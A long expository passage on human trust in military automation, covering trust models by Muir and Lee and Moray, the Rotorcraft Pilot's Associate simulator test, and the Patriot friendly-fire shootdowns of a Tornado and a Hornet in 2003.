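He also doubted that better machines would be given much more freedom to act. Commanders sometimes require pilots to identify a target by eye, partly because they don't trust the sensors. But he pointed out that rules of engagement are also "the politician's final means of controlling events on the battlefield," and politicians would still want that control even if the sensors were perfect.

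The organizers had asked whether there were decisions the team should never be trusted with, and what checks it needed. Participants barely answered either question. Both were near the top of a list of more than forty issues offered to participants, but neither is among the 41 that the six discussion groups ranked at the end. The groups did rank "Is trust an important issue and what do we mean by trust?" as a medium priority. The editors concluded that the team might deserve trust "providing we sort out these issues." They also wondered whether the declining interest in trust measured the meeting's success. Interest may have declined only because specialists preferred problems they could work on, such as displays and certification.

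Some speakers gave partial answers. Group Captain Miller thought absolute trust was impossible because neither people nor electronics are infallible. He would let a machine decide alone in routine tasks where mistakes were tolerable, but wanted both human and machine involved where lives were at risk. John Reising of Wright Laboratory was stricter. In his example of how a pilot and the software might divide their work, only the pilot could ever consent to the use of weapons.

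Reising also wanted "prime directives," fixed rules that would keep the software from surprising the pilot. He illustrated the idea with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. He admitted that the laws would need major changes, since a robot that obeyed them would never let a pilot take off on a combat mission, but his paper did not include a military version.

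### What operators said and what they did

The most detailed evidence at Cambridge came from the Royal Navy. Annette Simpson and George Brander had studied a prototype that combined reports from a ship's sensors into a single picture and judged what each object was and whether it was hostile. They used questionnaires, interviews, video recordings and software logs from trials in June 1992 and February 1993.

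After the first trial, half the operators said they trusted the system and a quarter were unsure. After the second, 40 percent trusted it and 40 percent were unsure. By then 90 percent thought they knew how accurate it was, but 80 percent could not say whether it was predictable. Such operators may know how often the system is right without knowing when to check it. The first trial's percentages are all multiples of 25, so it may have involved very few people.

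The operators' accounts of their own behavior were unreliable. After the second trial, 90 percent of them said they asked the system for explanations often or very often, but Simpson and Brander found from the logs and videos that the operators rarely did. During the recorded periods, nobody opened the window that displayed the system's uncertainty as a score. The explanations were slow to reach and had been written mainly for developers. Some operators also said they simply knew when the system was wrong.

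Operators were quite willing to overrule the system. The logs for the second trial contain 818 attempts to change its judgment of whether an object was hostile and 648 to change its judgment of what type of object it was. Operators often had information that the system lacked, such as a visual sighting. Yet many said that being able to get an explanation affected their trust, and one said he trusted the system as long as he knew why it was wrong.

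Trust ratings can also fail to reveal a fault. Robert Taylor and two colleagues reported an experiment with a simulated flying task in which software was supposed to adjust how much help it gave, but they made it give badly timed or inappropriate help. The participants compensated without noticing the fault, and their trust ratings followed how competent they believed the software to be.

### Muir's account of trust

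The Cambridge researchers drew heavily on Bonnie Muir, a psychologist who in 1987 had applied theories of trust between people to machines. As Raeth and Reising (1998) explain in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, she based trust on three expectations:

- *Persistence.* The machine will keep working in the same way, so the operator can learn how it behaves.
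- *Technical competence.* It will do its task correctly.
- *Fiduciary responsibility.* It will carry out its duties, especially where the operator depends on it for information or skills that nobody else has.

A pilot might expect a fuel planner to calculate the aircraft's range correctly but doubt that it would give a warning when the range became too short.

Muir also adapted a theory of how trust develops in close personal relationships. People first notice that a partner's behavior is predictable, then decide the partner is dependable, and eventually have faith that the partner will behave well in new situations. She expected trust in machines to develop in the same order.

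*Trust in automation* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Operators had to heat the milk enough to make it safe without spoiling it, and could control the pump by hand or leave it on automatic. Muir and Moray varied how well the pump followed its settings and how accurately its display showed what it was doing.

Operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that did not affect the plant's output. Operators who distrusted one function of a component came to distrust another function of the same component, but not a separate component. They used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

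According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, which set out plans for a new test, the 1996 results suggested that trust developed in the opposite order to the one Muir had predicted, with faith first. One possible reason is that a newcomer has no record of the machine's behavior to judge it by.

This finding has not held up well. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Jieun Lee, who led the replication, had also tested the idea in a driving simulator for her doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). There, dependability was generally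 the best predictor throughout, but trust still grew with use, fell after faults and recovered when the machine worked properly again. Her first experiment had only 12 participants, all men, so it could not settle the question alone.

### An equation for trust

John Lee and Neville Moray tried to describe these rises and falls mathematically. In a 1992 experiment, operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant with automatic controllers they could turn on or off, and rated their trust in the plant from 1 to 10. Sometimes the researchers made the plant deviate from its settings, so an operator who set a value of 14 might get more or less. These errors varied from moment to moment but averaged 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent, which Lee and Moray coded as faults of size 1, 2, 3 and 4.

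They fitted an equation to the ratings. With its coefficients multiplied out, the version that Raeth and Reising reproduce is

*T*ₜ = 0.57 *T*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062 *P*ₜ − 0.013 *P*ₜ₋₁ − 0.74 *F*ₜ + 0.296 *F*ₜ₋₁

where *T* is trust, *P* is performance as a percentage of the best possible, and *F* is the code for the fault. The small *t* marks the current trial, which lasted about six minutes, and *t* − 1 marks the one before.

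Suppose the plant has been running without faults at 80 percent of its best performance. Trust settles at 9.1. A 30 percent fault, coded 3, then appears and cuts performance to 70 percent. Trust in that trial is

0.57 × 9.1 + 0.062 × 70 − 0.013 × 80 − 0.74 × 3 = 6.3

The fault accounts for 2.2 points of the drop, and the loss of performance for the other 0.6. So trust would have fallen sharply even if the operator had kept the plant's output steady. This fits Muir and Moray's finding that incompetence in the automation reduces trust even when it does no harm.

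The table continues the example for a fault that lasts one trial and for one that nobody fixes.

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Most of the lost trust returns as soon as the fault disappears, but the last half point takes several trials to recover. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling until it levels off at about 4.9. Operators in this example never give up on the machine completely, perhaps because it still does most of its job.

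The equation works only within limits. If performance stays above about 88 percent without faults, predicted trust eventually exceeds 10, the top of the scale. The codes also mean that a rise in the error from 15 to 20 percent lowers predicted trust as much as a rise from 20 to 30. More importantly, trust involves exposure to harm. These operators risked little more than a poor result in a simulation, whereas an F-16 pilot who leaves the ground-collision system on trusts it with the aircraft and their own life.

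### Trust minus self-confidence

Trust alone did not explain when operators switched to manual control. An operator who distrusted the automatic pump might keep using it because working it by hand seemed even riskier, so Lee and Moray also asked operators how confident they were in their manual control. They reported in 1994 that operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when the reverse was true. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, treat this as an established finding about automation in general.

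Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust ratings from 7 to 4. The operator with a self-confidence of 5 takes over, while the one with a self-confidence of 3 leaves the machine on. A log would show different reliance, even though they trusted the machine equally.

The full model also included how much operators had been using the automation and their individual bias for or against it. In the dissertation behind the 1994 paper, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the model accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results and linked the biases to operators' general attitudes toward automation.

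Calibrated trust is therefore not enough for good decisions about when to take over. If an automatic controller succeeds in 80 runs out of 100 and an operator would succeed in 70, the operator should leave it on. An operator who knows the controller's success rate but expects to succeed in 90 runs by hand will take over and succeed in ten fewer. Practice at manual control with accurate scoring might correct this mistake, but a better explanation of how the controller works would not.

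### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two main errors *misuse*, relying on automation too much, and *disuse*, neglecting automation that would help. Researchers still use these terms. They also described *abuse*, in which designers or managers automate a job without considering how well people will be able to do the rest of it.

Misuse includes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. A person may follow bad advice that other instruments contradict, or miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Borenstein's imaginary operator, who pressed the red button because the computer recommended it, made the first error. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid did worse at a monitoring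 task than students without one.

Muir and Moray's finding about monitoring helps explain why misuse can persist. Watching a machine less is efficient when the machine deserves trust, but an operator who trusts it too much will also watch it less, and so may miss the faults that would show the trust is misplaced. Disuse can persist for a similar reason, because an operator who always works by hand will not find out when engineers have fixed the automatic controller.

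Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, also distinguished trust from reliance. They argued that designers should make calibration their central goal, matching trust to the machine's abilities instead of simply increasing it. Trust that exceeds those abilities leads to misuse, and trust that falls short leads to disuse.

They also distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. If a missile warning system is right 95 percent of the time over open water but only 60 percent over a city, a pilot whose trust barely changes between the two has poor resolution. Trust should also be specific to each function and situation. Muir and Moray's results suggest that users of the Pilot's Associate would have found this harder if its advice on fuel and on tactics seemed to come from the same component.

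### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Even an operator with well-calibrated trust must be able to take over from the automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes operators less likely to have this ability. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to the operator. That usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But manual skills deteriorate without practice, and an operator who has only been watching has a weaker sense of what the plant is doing. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge added that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

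More reliable automation gives pilots less practice at taking over. If a pilot flies 200 hours a year and the automatic system fails every 10 hours, the pilot has to take over 20 times a year. If it fails every 1,000 hours, the pilot takes over once in five years. The second system is much safer on most flights, but its pilot will be out of practice when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation might require the greatest investment in training.

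She based her argument on reasoning and industrial experience, not on an experiment of her own. Practice by hand or in a simulator can partly remedy the problem, but she pointed out that unforeseen faults can't be simulated.

Given Lee and Moray's results, the loss of skill may also lead pilots to misjudge when to take over. A pilot who stays confident after losing skill will take over too readily, while one who loses confidence as well may stay with a failing machine. The Tornado commander's trust depended on a pilot who could override the radar and then fly the aircraft well enough to survive.

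### A formula for dividing a pilot's work

Peter Raeth and John Reising wanted software that would take over the right amount of work without asking the pilot each time, as it would under what they called the "mother may I" approach. They thought the software could do this by estimating the pilot's trust from moment to moment. An early version of the idea appeared at the Cambridge workshop. In the 1998 version, they adapted Lee and Moray's equations to a three-hour attack on a ground target, divided into 900 steps of 12 seconds.

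The main changes to the trust equation were new codes for no fault and complete failure, a weighted average of past events in place of the previous trial alone, and a limit on how far trust could recover when the pilot was in danger. A simulated "experienced" pilot gave older events more weight than an "inexperienced" one.

The second equation predicts how much of the work the pilot will hand over. If *A* is the automation's share, *S* the pilot's self-confidence and *B* the pilot's general acceptance of automation, all as percentages, then for the experienced pilot

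*A*ₜ = 0.10 *A*ₜ₋₁ + 0.80 (*T* − *S*) + 0.10 *B*

with trust now also a percentage. For the inexperienced pilot, the last two weights are 0.33 and 0.57. Raeth and Reising set *B* at 50 for both pilots. They did not measure self-confidence but calculated it as 100 minus the level of danger.

Suppose danger is 45 percent, so self-confidence is 55, and the pilot's trust is 85. If the automation has been doing 40 percent of the work, the experienced pilot hands over 4 + 24 + 5 = 33 percent in the next step, and the inexperienced pilot hands over about 42 percent.

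Some of the formula's other results are hard to believe. On a quiet part of the flight, with danger at 10 percent and trust at 90 percent, trust and self-confidence cancel out. The share that the experienced pilot gives the automation then settles at about 6 percent, so the pilot does almost everything by hand even though the machine is reliable and there is little danger. With danger at 80 percent and trust at 85 percent, the share rises to about 63 percent.

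A pilot may reasonably hand over more work to automation under fire, when the pilot has the most to do. But Raeth and Reising cited experiments by Riley suggesting that when errors would be more serious, people rely less on automation that has proved unreliable. They tried to include this by letting danger limit trust, but danger can lower the ceiling on trust by at most 1.7 points out of 10, while it can reduce self-confidence from 100 percent to zero. They also acknowledged that danger might make some people more confident, citing a Hollywood stuntman who said he felt calm only during a dangerous stunt.

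Raeth and Reising acknowledged other weaknesses. Lee told them that his trials had lasted six minutes, 30 times as long as the steps in their simulation. Moray told them that looking further back than one trial had not improved the original equation's fit, so they based their simulated pilots' longer memories on their own reading of the literature. A complete failure, coded as 5, immediately lowers trust by only 0.74 points more than a 35 percent error does. The simulated pilots notice every fault and judge its size perfectly, yet still have more than 10 percent trust after seven failures.

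No real pilots took part in the tests. The model predicted that two failures would lower the experienced pilot's trust to 46 and then 45 percent, and the inexperienced pilot's to 45 and then 42 percent. Raeth and Reising had not checked whether such small differences were statistically meaningful. They hoped to try the model with pilots in a cockpit simulator.

A simulator test might have improved the coefficients, but the formula would still have predicted what a pilot was likely to hand over, which may not be what the pilot should hand over. Software following the formula would return work to an already overloaded pilot who wrongly distrusted a good system, and would give more work to a bad system that the pilot trusted too much. Raeth and Reising suggested that a later model could look for the division of work that produced the best performance. They would have needed to know how performance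 changed with each division, but in their simulations they had set the level of performance in advance.

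## The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate and its 1998 simulator test

Raeth and Reising had tested their formula only on simulated pilots. In early 1998, a US Army program tested a working associate with eight real pilots and set a passing score for their opinions of it. The program, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, was a five-year, $80 million research contract to build an associate for attack and scout helicopters, which carry two pilots. Miller and Hannen, who worked on it at Honeywell and Boeing, called it the Army's largest research and development commitment.

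The designers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate put pilots' acceptance ahead of every other goal. Miller and Dorneich (2006) recall in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* that pilots in associate programs often refused to use an associate in realistic conditions unless they could control or at least override it.

The helicopter's advanced equipment package supplied the sensors, radios and targeting systems, each of which did one job regardless of the crew's goals. The associate, a layer of software on top of these systems, kept a running list of the crew's tasks, planned routes and attacks, and arranged the screens to match.

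Suppose an enemy vehicle appears while the crew is flying toward its objective with the planned route on the map. The software starts a task called "actions on contact." It zooms the map in on the threat, removes the route markings and shows the area the enemy's weapons can reach. If the crew decides to attack, a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page.

The equipment package also recommended a position for the crew to attack from. It explained the recommendation in a pop-up window, with nine scores based on the Army's standard criteria for judging such positions. Pilots already knew the criteria, so this explanation was probably easier to use than a list of rules. But the window covered part of the map and could hide the enemy, so the associate moved it to where it would cover the least important symbols.

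### Dividing each task in advance

The designers wanted the associate to share work with the crew, but only in ways the pilots had already approved. Miller and Hannen use the example of a spot report, a message describing an enemy the crew has just found. The pilots might authorize three ways of handling it:

- The copilot writes and sends the report.
- The software prepares the report, and the copilot approves it.
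- The software handles the report without asking.

The pilots could also mark one option as strongly preferred. When the task came up, the software would score each permitted option by how much work it would leave for the crew, and subtract points if it went against the pilots' expectations. The software might leave the report to the copilot on a quiet flight, as the crew preferred, but send it itself under fire, if the work saved outweighed that preference.

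This is a fairly exact form of prearranged authority. The software will never send a report without asking unless the crew has approved the last option. If the crew approves all three, however, a scoring formula chooses among them, and the crew may not know during a fight who is writing the report. Lizza and colleagues had worried about the same confusion in the Pilot's Associate.

### Four buttons

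Like its Air Force predecessor, the helicopter associate relied on intent inference, which mattered most when the sensors missed something. The sensors could not detect rifle fire, for example, but the software could infer it if the pilot began to swerve and swing a weapon around.

The new feature was a way to see the inference and correct it. Each pilot had four small lighted buttons at the upper right of the instrument panel. They showed, in a few words, what the software had inferred about

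1. the general stage of the mission,
2. the pilot's most important task,
3. the copilot's most important task, and
4. the associate's own most important task.

If a label was wrong, the pilot could press the button and enter another task. For example, a pilot who had swerved for some other reason could replace "actions on contact," and the software would rearrange the screens for the new task.

Here the human overrides the machine's inference, and everything that depends on the inference changes with it. Switching the associate off would also have removed the unwanted threat display, but the crew would have lost the rest of its help. Miller and Dorneich call an off switch "particularly coarse-grained" for this reason. They suggest finer controls, including asking the user before changing a display, giving notice of the change, and providing a quick way back to the previous display.

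If neither pilot noticed a wrong label on the buttons, the software would still carry on with the wrong task.

### How the test worked

Four crews of two came to Boeing's simulator in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. The pilots averaged 13.9 hours of classroom training and 10.8 hours in the simulator over two weeks. The simulator had complete cockpits. People played the roles of the headquarters, the artillery and up to three accompanying helicopters, and sometimes changed the crew's orders mid-mission.

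Each crew flew 14 short scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes, seven with the associate and seven without. The crews then flew four full missions each, two with the associate and two without, lasting an hour to an hour and a half. In these they were free to choose their own tactics. Some crews began the full missions with the associate and others without it, so that practice would not favor either condition.

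The crews had the advanced equipment package in both conditions. This was a good choice, because if Boeing had compared a helicopter with new sensors and an associate to one with neither, much of any improvement credited to the associate could have come from the sensors. Heers and Casper (1998) compared the advanced package with older equipment in a separate simulation for the same program, described in *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*. Their four crews reported less work and a better grasp of the situation with the newer package.

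The simulated associate inferred intent for only one task, actions on contact, and lacked the design's automatic division of tasks, because the team had run short of time and money. The test mainly covered how the software managed the screens by choosing pages and symbols, placing windows, and moving and zooming the map.

### The pass mark and the ratings

The pilots filled in questionnaires after their last full mission in each condition, marking their answers on a line from 1 to 5. The pass mark for each display behavior, set before the test, was an average of 3.5, which for most behaviors was halfway between "of use" and "of considerable use." On the map question, pilots instead rated how well they could follow the situation, from "terrible" to "excellent."

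Three of the four behaviors passed. Having a figure to meet was progress, since the Pilot's Associate had no comparable one in its statement of work, but it measured pilots' opinions, not accuracy. It was also an average, so a behavior would pass if six pilots gave it 4 and the other two gave it 2, or "not very useful."

The pilots also rated how well the associate inferred their intent, and how useful they found the buttons.

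| Question | Average | Meaning on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| How often did "actions on contact" start when it should? | 4.15 | A little above "frequently" |
| How often did it start when the pilot meant to fly on past the threat? | 2.40 | Between "seldom" and "now and then" |
| How useful was the button for the mission? | 4.4 | Above "of considerable use" |
| How useful were the buttons for the pilot's and copilot's tasks? | 4.3 each | Above "of considerable use" |
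| How useful was the button for the associate's task? | 4.0 | "Of considerable use" |

The two ratings for intent do not give an error rate. Suppose a crew wants to deal with four threats and fly past twenty others. If the software starts the task for 90 percent of the four and 20 percent of the twenty, it will on average be right 3.6 times and wrong 4 times. A pilot could fairly answer "frequently" to one question and "seldom" to the other, even though more than half of the starts were mistakes. Miller and Hannen planned to make the software better at recognizing a deliberate attack, which it had sometimes treated as an unexpected contact.

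On average, the pilots said they overrode or corrected the display behaviors between "seldom" and "now and then." They corrected the choice of symbols least often. They corrected at least one other behavior more often than "now and then," toward "frequently."

These accounts rely on the pilots' memories, which may be inaccurate. The Royal Navy operators in Simpson and Brander's study remembered asking for explanations far more often than the logs showed. Miller and Hannen do not report how often the pilots pressed the buttons or how many wrong inferences went uncorrected. Some pilots also complained that they had too little training with the buttons.

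The workload results are the strongest in the paper. Pilots rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which a higher score means a harder job.

| | Without the associate | With the associate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 57 | 46 |
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 |
| Effort | 63 | 49 |
| Physical demand | 54 | 40 |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 |

The overall drop of 11 points was statistically significant even with so few pilots. The drops in time pressure, effort and physical demand were also significant, but the drop in frustration was not. By the pilots' own account, then, the associate saved them more work than watching and correcting it required.

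It is less clear whether the pilots flew the missions better. They rated themselves over half a point more effective with the associate on the five-point scale, but the workload questionnaire also included a rating of their own performance, and the associate made no reliable difference to it. Miller and Hannen suggest that the pilots may have judged their performance in each cockpit against what they should have achieved with it.

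### Why all eight left it on

The pilots could switch off any of the display behaviors before or during the full missions, but all eight left every one on throughout. Miller and Hannen took this as "a sign of trust in, and perceived benefit from" the software.

The pilots relied on the software, but there were reasons other than trust to leave it on. A pilot could fix a wrong page or a badly placed window in a moment, and nobody could die in the simulator, so relying on the software carried little risk. The pilots also knew that they had come to try out the associate, and may have thought that switching it off would defeat the purpose.

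Eight pilots are also too few to rule out that many others would have switched something off. Even if 31 percent of Army pilots would have done so, a random group of eight would all leave everything on about one time in twenty. If the two pilots in each crew decided together, there were only four independent decisions, and the 31 percent rises to 53 percent.

The pilots may have had long enough to decide that a display was convenient, but they had little time to learn when the software would fail and how far to trust it. Their 25 hours of training covered both the equipment and the associate. In the test, each crew flew with the associate for four to nine hours, and only two or three of those hours were the full missions that Miller and Hannen cite as evidence of trust.

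The people who reported the results had also built the system, and the test took place at the main contractor's site. The pilots spent two weeks with the development team, which may have made their ratings more favorable. The ratings could still be accurate, and Miller and Hannen were open about the false inferences and the missing parts.

The missing task division limits the result more than any of this. The pilots accepted software that rearranged their screens, but the test didn't include software that took over a task and sent a report without asking. It therefore provides no evidence about the design's most ambitious use of prearranged authority.

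The test shows that these pilots would tolerate mistakes they could see and fix. Lizza and colleagues had expected pilots to forgive an associate less readily than a human, yet these eight rated the software highly despite false inferences and occasional corrections. Miller and Hannen thought the buttons might have contributed to the high ratings, along with the software's predictability, which the pilots rated close to "always." They could not separate the two effects because every crew that flew with the associate also had the buttons.

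### Performance data, flight tests and fate

Miller and Hannen were still analyzing the measured performance data and promised to report them in a later paper. Benes and Robertson presented Boeing's account, *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*, at a helicopter engineering conference. Miller and Dorneich cite the 1999 paper as an example of associates improving human performance, although its performance figures are the pilots' ratings of their own performance.

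Miller and Hannen expected the flights to begin in July 1998, but the associate first flew in an Apache Longbow that October. Boeing (1998) scheduled full demonstrations for January and February 1999. In late July 1999, Boeing (1999) showed the system to reporters and officials at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and said it would need more tests before the Army could field it.

By October, Boeing (1999) had reported more than 91 successful sorties and 44 demonstration flights. These exposed crews to real danger, so they could have tested trust better than the simulator did. But in its announcement Boeing did not give the number of corrections or wrong inferences, or define a successful sortie. It also promised that the pilot could accept or reject any action the associate suggested, but noted that the associate could start some actions itself when it met the enemy. The promise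 does not clearly cover those actions.

For a while the Army seemed likely to adopt the system. Lopez reported in FlightGlobal in 2000 that the Apache program office had "embraced" it and wanted it in a batch of 218 rebuilt helicopters from 2007. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (November 2004) described the Army as ready to install it in the Apache's Block III upgrade. Both articles describe plans, and neither shows that a regular unit ever received the associate.

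The complete system does not appear to have entered service. In 2006, Miller and Dorneich named Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office, as the most fully deployed associate up to that time.

Parts of the helicopter software flew again. *Hunter standoff killer team (HSKT) ground and flight test results* (Moreland, Ennis and colleagues, 2007) describes how engineers reused its decision aids in two new demonstration systems, the Warfighter's Associate for the Apache and the Mobile Commander's Associate for a command version of the Black Hawk. Both helped crews do their usual work and control a Hunter unmanned aircraft.

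## Override in service: Patriot missiles and fighter aircraft

Neither the Pilot's Associate nor the complete helicopter associate seems to have reached a regular unit, so their rules about who could overrule whom were never used in war, unlike those of the Army's Patriot air and missile defense system. Patriot entered service in 1984 with two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until a human authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it, which is roughly level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

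*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. DARPA's 1983 plan expected "almost complete reliance" on automation for this kind of defense. Patriot operated at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent more than 35 years on air defense systems, took part in early studies which suggested that Patriot's software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance was to leave the automatic mode off.

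That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to handle every step, so they switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results, though it had less reason to be than it thought. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how a timing error, which grew the longer the computer ran, made one battery miss a missile that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran. Technicians had already written a fix, but they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper urging caution about the automatic mode, but could not persuade the Army's system and training developers.

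### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew on the ground saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They fired a Patriot missile, which killed both of the Tornado's crew.

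The imaginary carrier program described earlier, with its rule that a silent aircraft is probably hostile, would have made the same mistake. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The software also defined anti-radiation missiles so broadly, covering types from all over the world, that a Tornado coming in to land fitted the definition.

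The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. He does not explain the difference, and may have been counting from a later point.

The discrepancy matters because waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board thought the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting must have seemed more dangerous than firing. Their training also discouraged waiting, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practiced recognizing generic threats rather than false alarms. They had little other information because their communications equipment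 was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. Breaking Defense describes Patriot batteries at the time as firing automatically unless a human overrode them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that this battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator accepted the software's identification and authorized the shot. The British board found that the crew launched the missile, which fits Scharre's account better. If he is right, the operator approved the shot after the software misclassified the aircraft, rather than failing to veto an automatic launch.

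The US investigation found no negligence. The crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The Hornet

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before it fired again. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the software could select a target but not fire at it. No missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready, so nobody had to react in time to stop one.

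On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18 Hornets were returning to their carrier from near Karbala when Patriot falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding adds that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks." The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. When the interceptor turned on its own seeker to find the reported missile, it found one of the Hornets instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

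In US Central Command's version, as summarized in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the launches were deliberate. Two batteries and the command center all mistook the Hornet for a missile. Their agreement made them more confident, and the center ordered two launches. The two versions conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, the threat looked real to the people watching it. If interference between the radars caused the error, though, a second battery's report was weak confirmation, because the same fault could have misled both.

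On Hawley's account, human override failed as well as the classification. The operators had a working means of stopping the system and removed it without realizing that this amounted to permission to fire. The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

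### Would more human control have helped?

In 2003, nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas, and a Defense Science Board task force (2005) judged that Patriot had certainly stopped eight of them and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, or more than 4,000 for every missile. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. It would classify 99.98 percent of those flights correctly but still report about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones. An operator who trusted the system because of that accuracy would be wrong about almost half of its alarms.

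The task force concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, and it wanted operators to have more control. Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information to question a classification. He puts more of the blame on the way the Army buys software, in which users do most of their testing too late to change the design. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but the developers had not fully corrected the problem and training did not cover it.

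Ding's argument is stronger in the case of the Tornado. A crew with a minute to spare could have waited, but only if they had a reason to doubt the symbol. A narrower definition of the threat, or having the missing identification code, would have made the mistake less likely without relying on anyone to be suspicious at three in the morning. In the case of the Hornet, more control would have helped if it had come with a clear display of what "ready" would do.

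The Air Force, which controls Patriot's use in the field, responded immediately by withdrawing the batteries' permission to fire, even in self-defense. A battery would often have had no time to ask for it back, so this more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks, and that operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. Trainees now also practice questioning the software's classifications. Hawley still found similar errors in later tests, especially when events departed from the script, and complained that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In his view, an automated system with a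 poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

Consent to each shot does not prevent misidentification either. In March 2026 three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, though all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defenses. Later reporting, described in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter, and if that is correct, a pilot probably made the mistake.

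### When the aircraft overrides the pilot

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has been in service since 2014. It overrides a pilot who may be unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery at that moment, rolling upright and then pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. The software flies the recovery only when the path is about to touch the margin, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

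An automatic recovery system can wait longer before acting than one that only warns the pilot, because it doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time. As a rough example, an F-16 diving at 250 meters per second at an angle of 30 degrees loses 125 meters of height every second. Pulling up takes about 210 meters, or about 340 meters if the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright. For the pilot's reaction time, the table uses McDaniel's estimates of one second for an attentive pilot and four seconds for a busy one.

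| Who flies the recovery | Height needed in a 30-degree dive | Height needed in a 60-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 340 m | 1,010 m |
| A pilot who reacts in one second | 465 m | 1,230 m |
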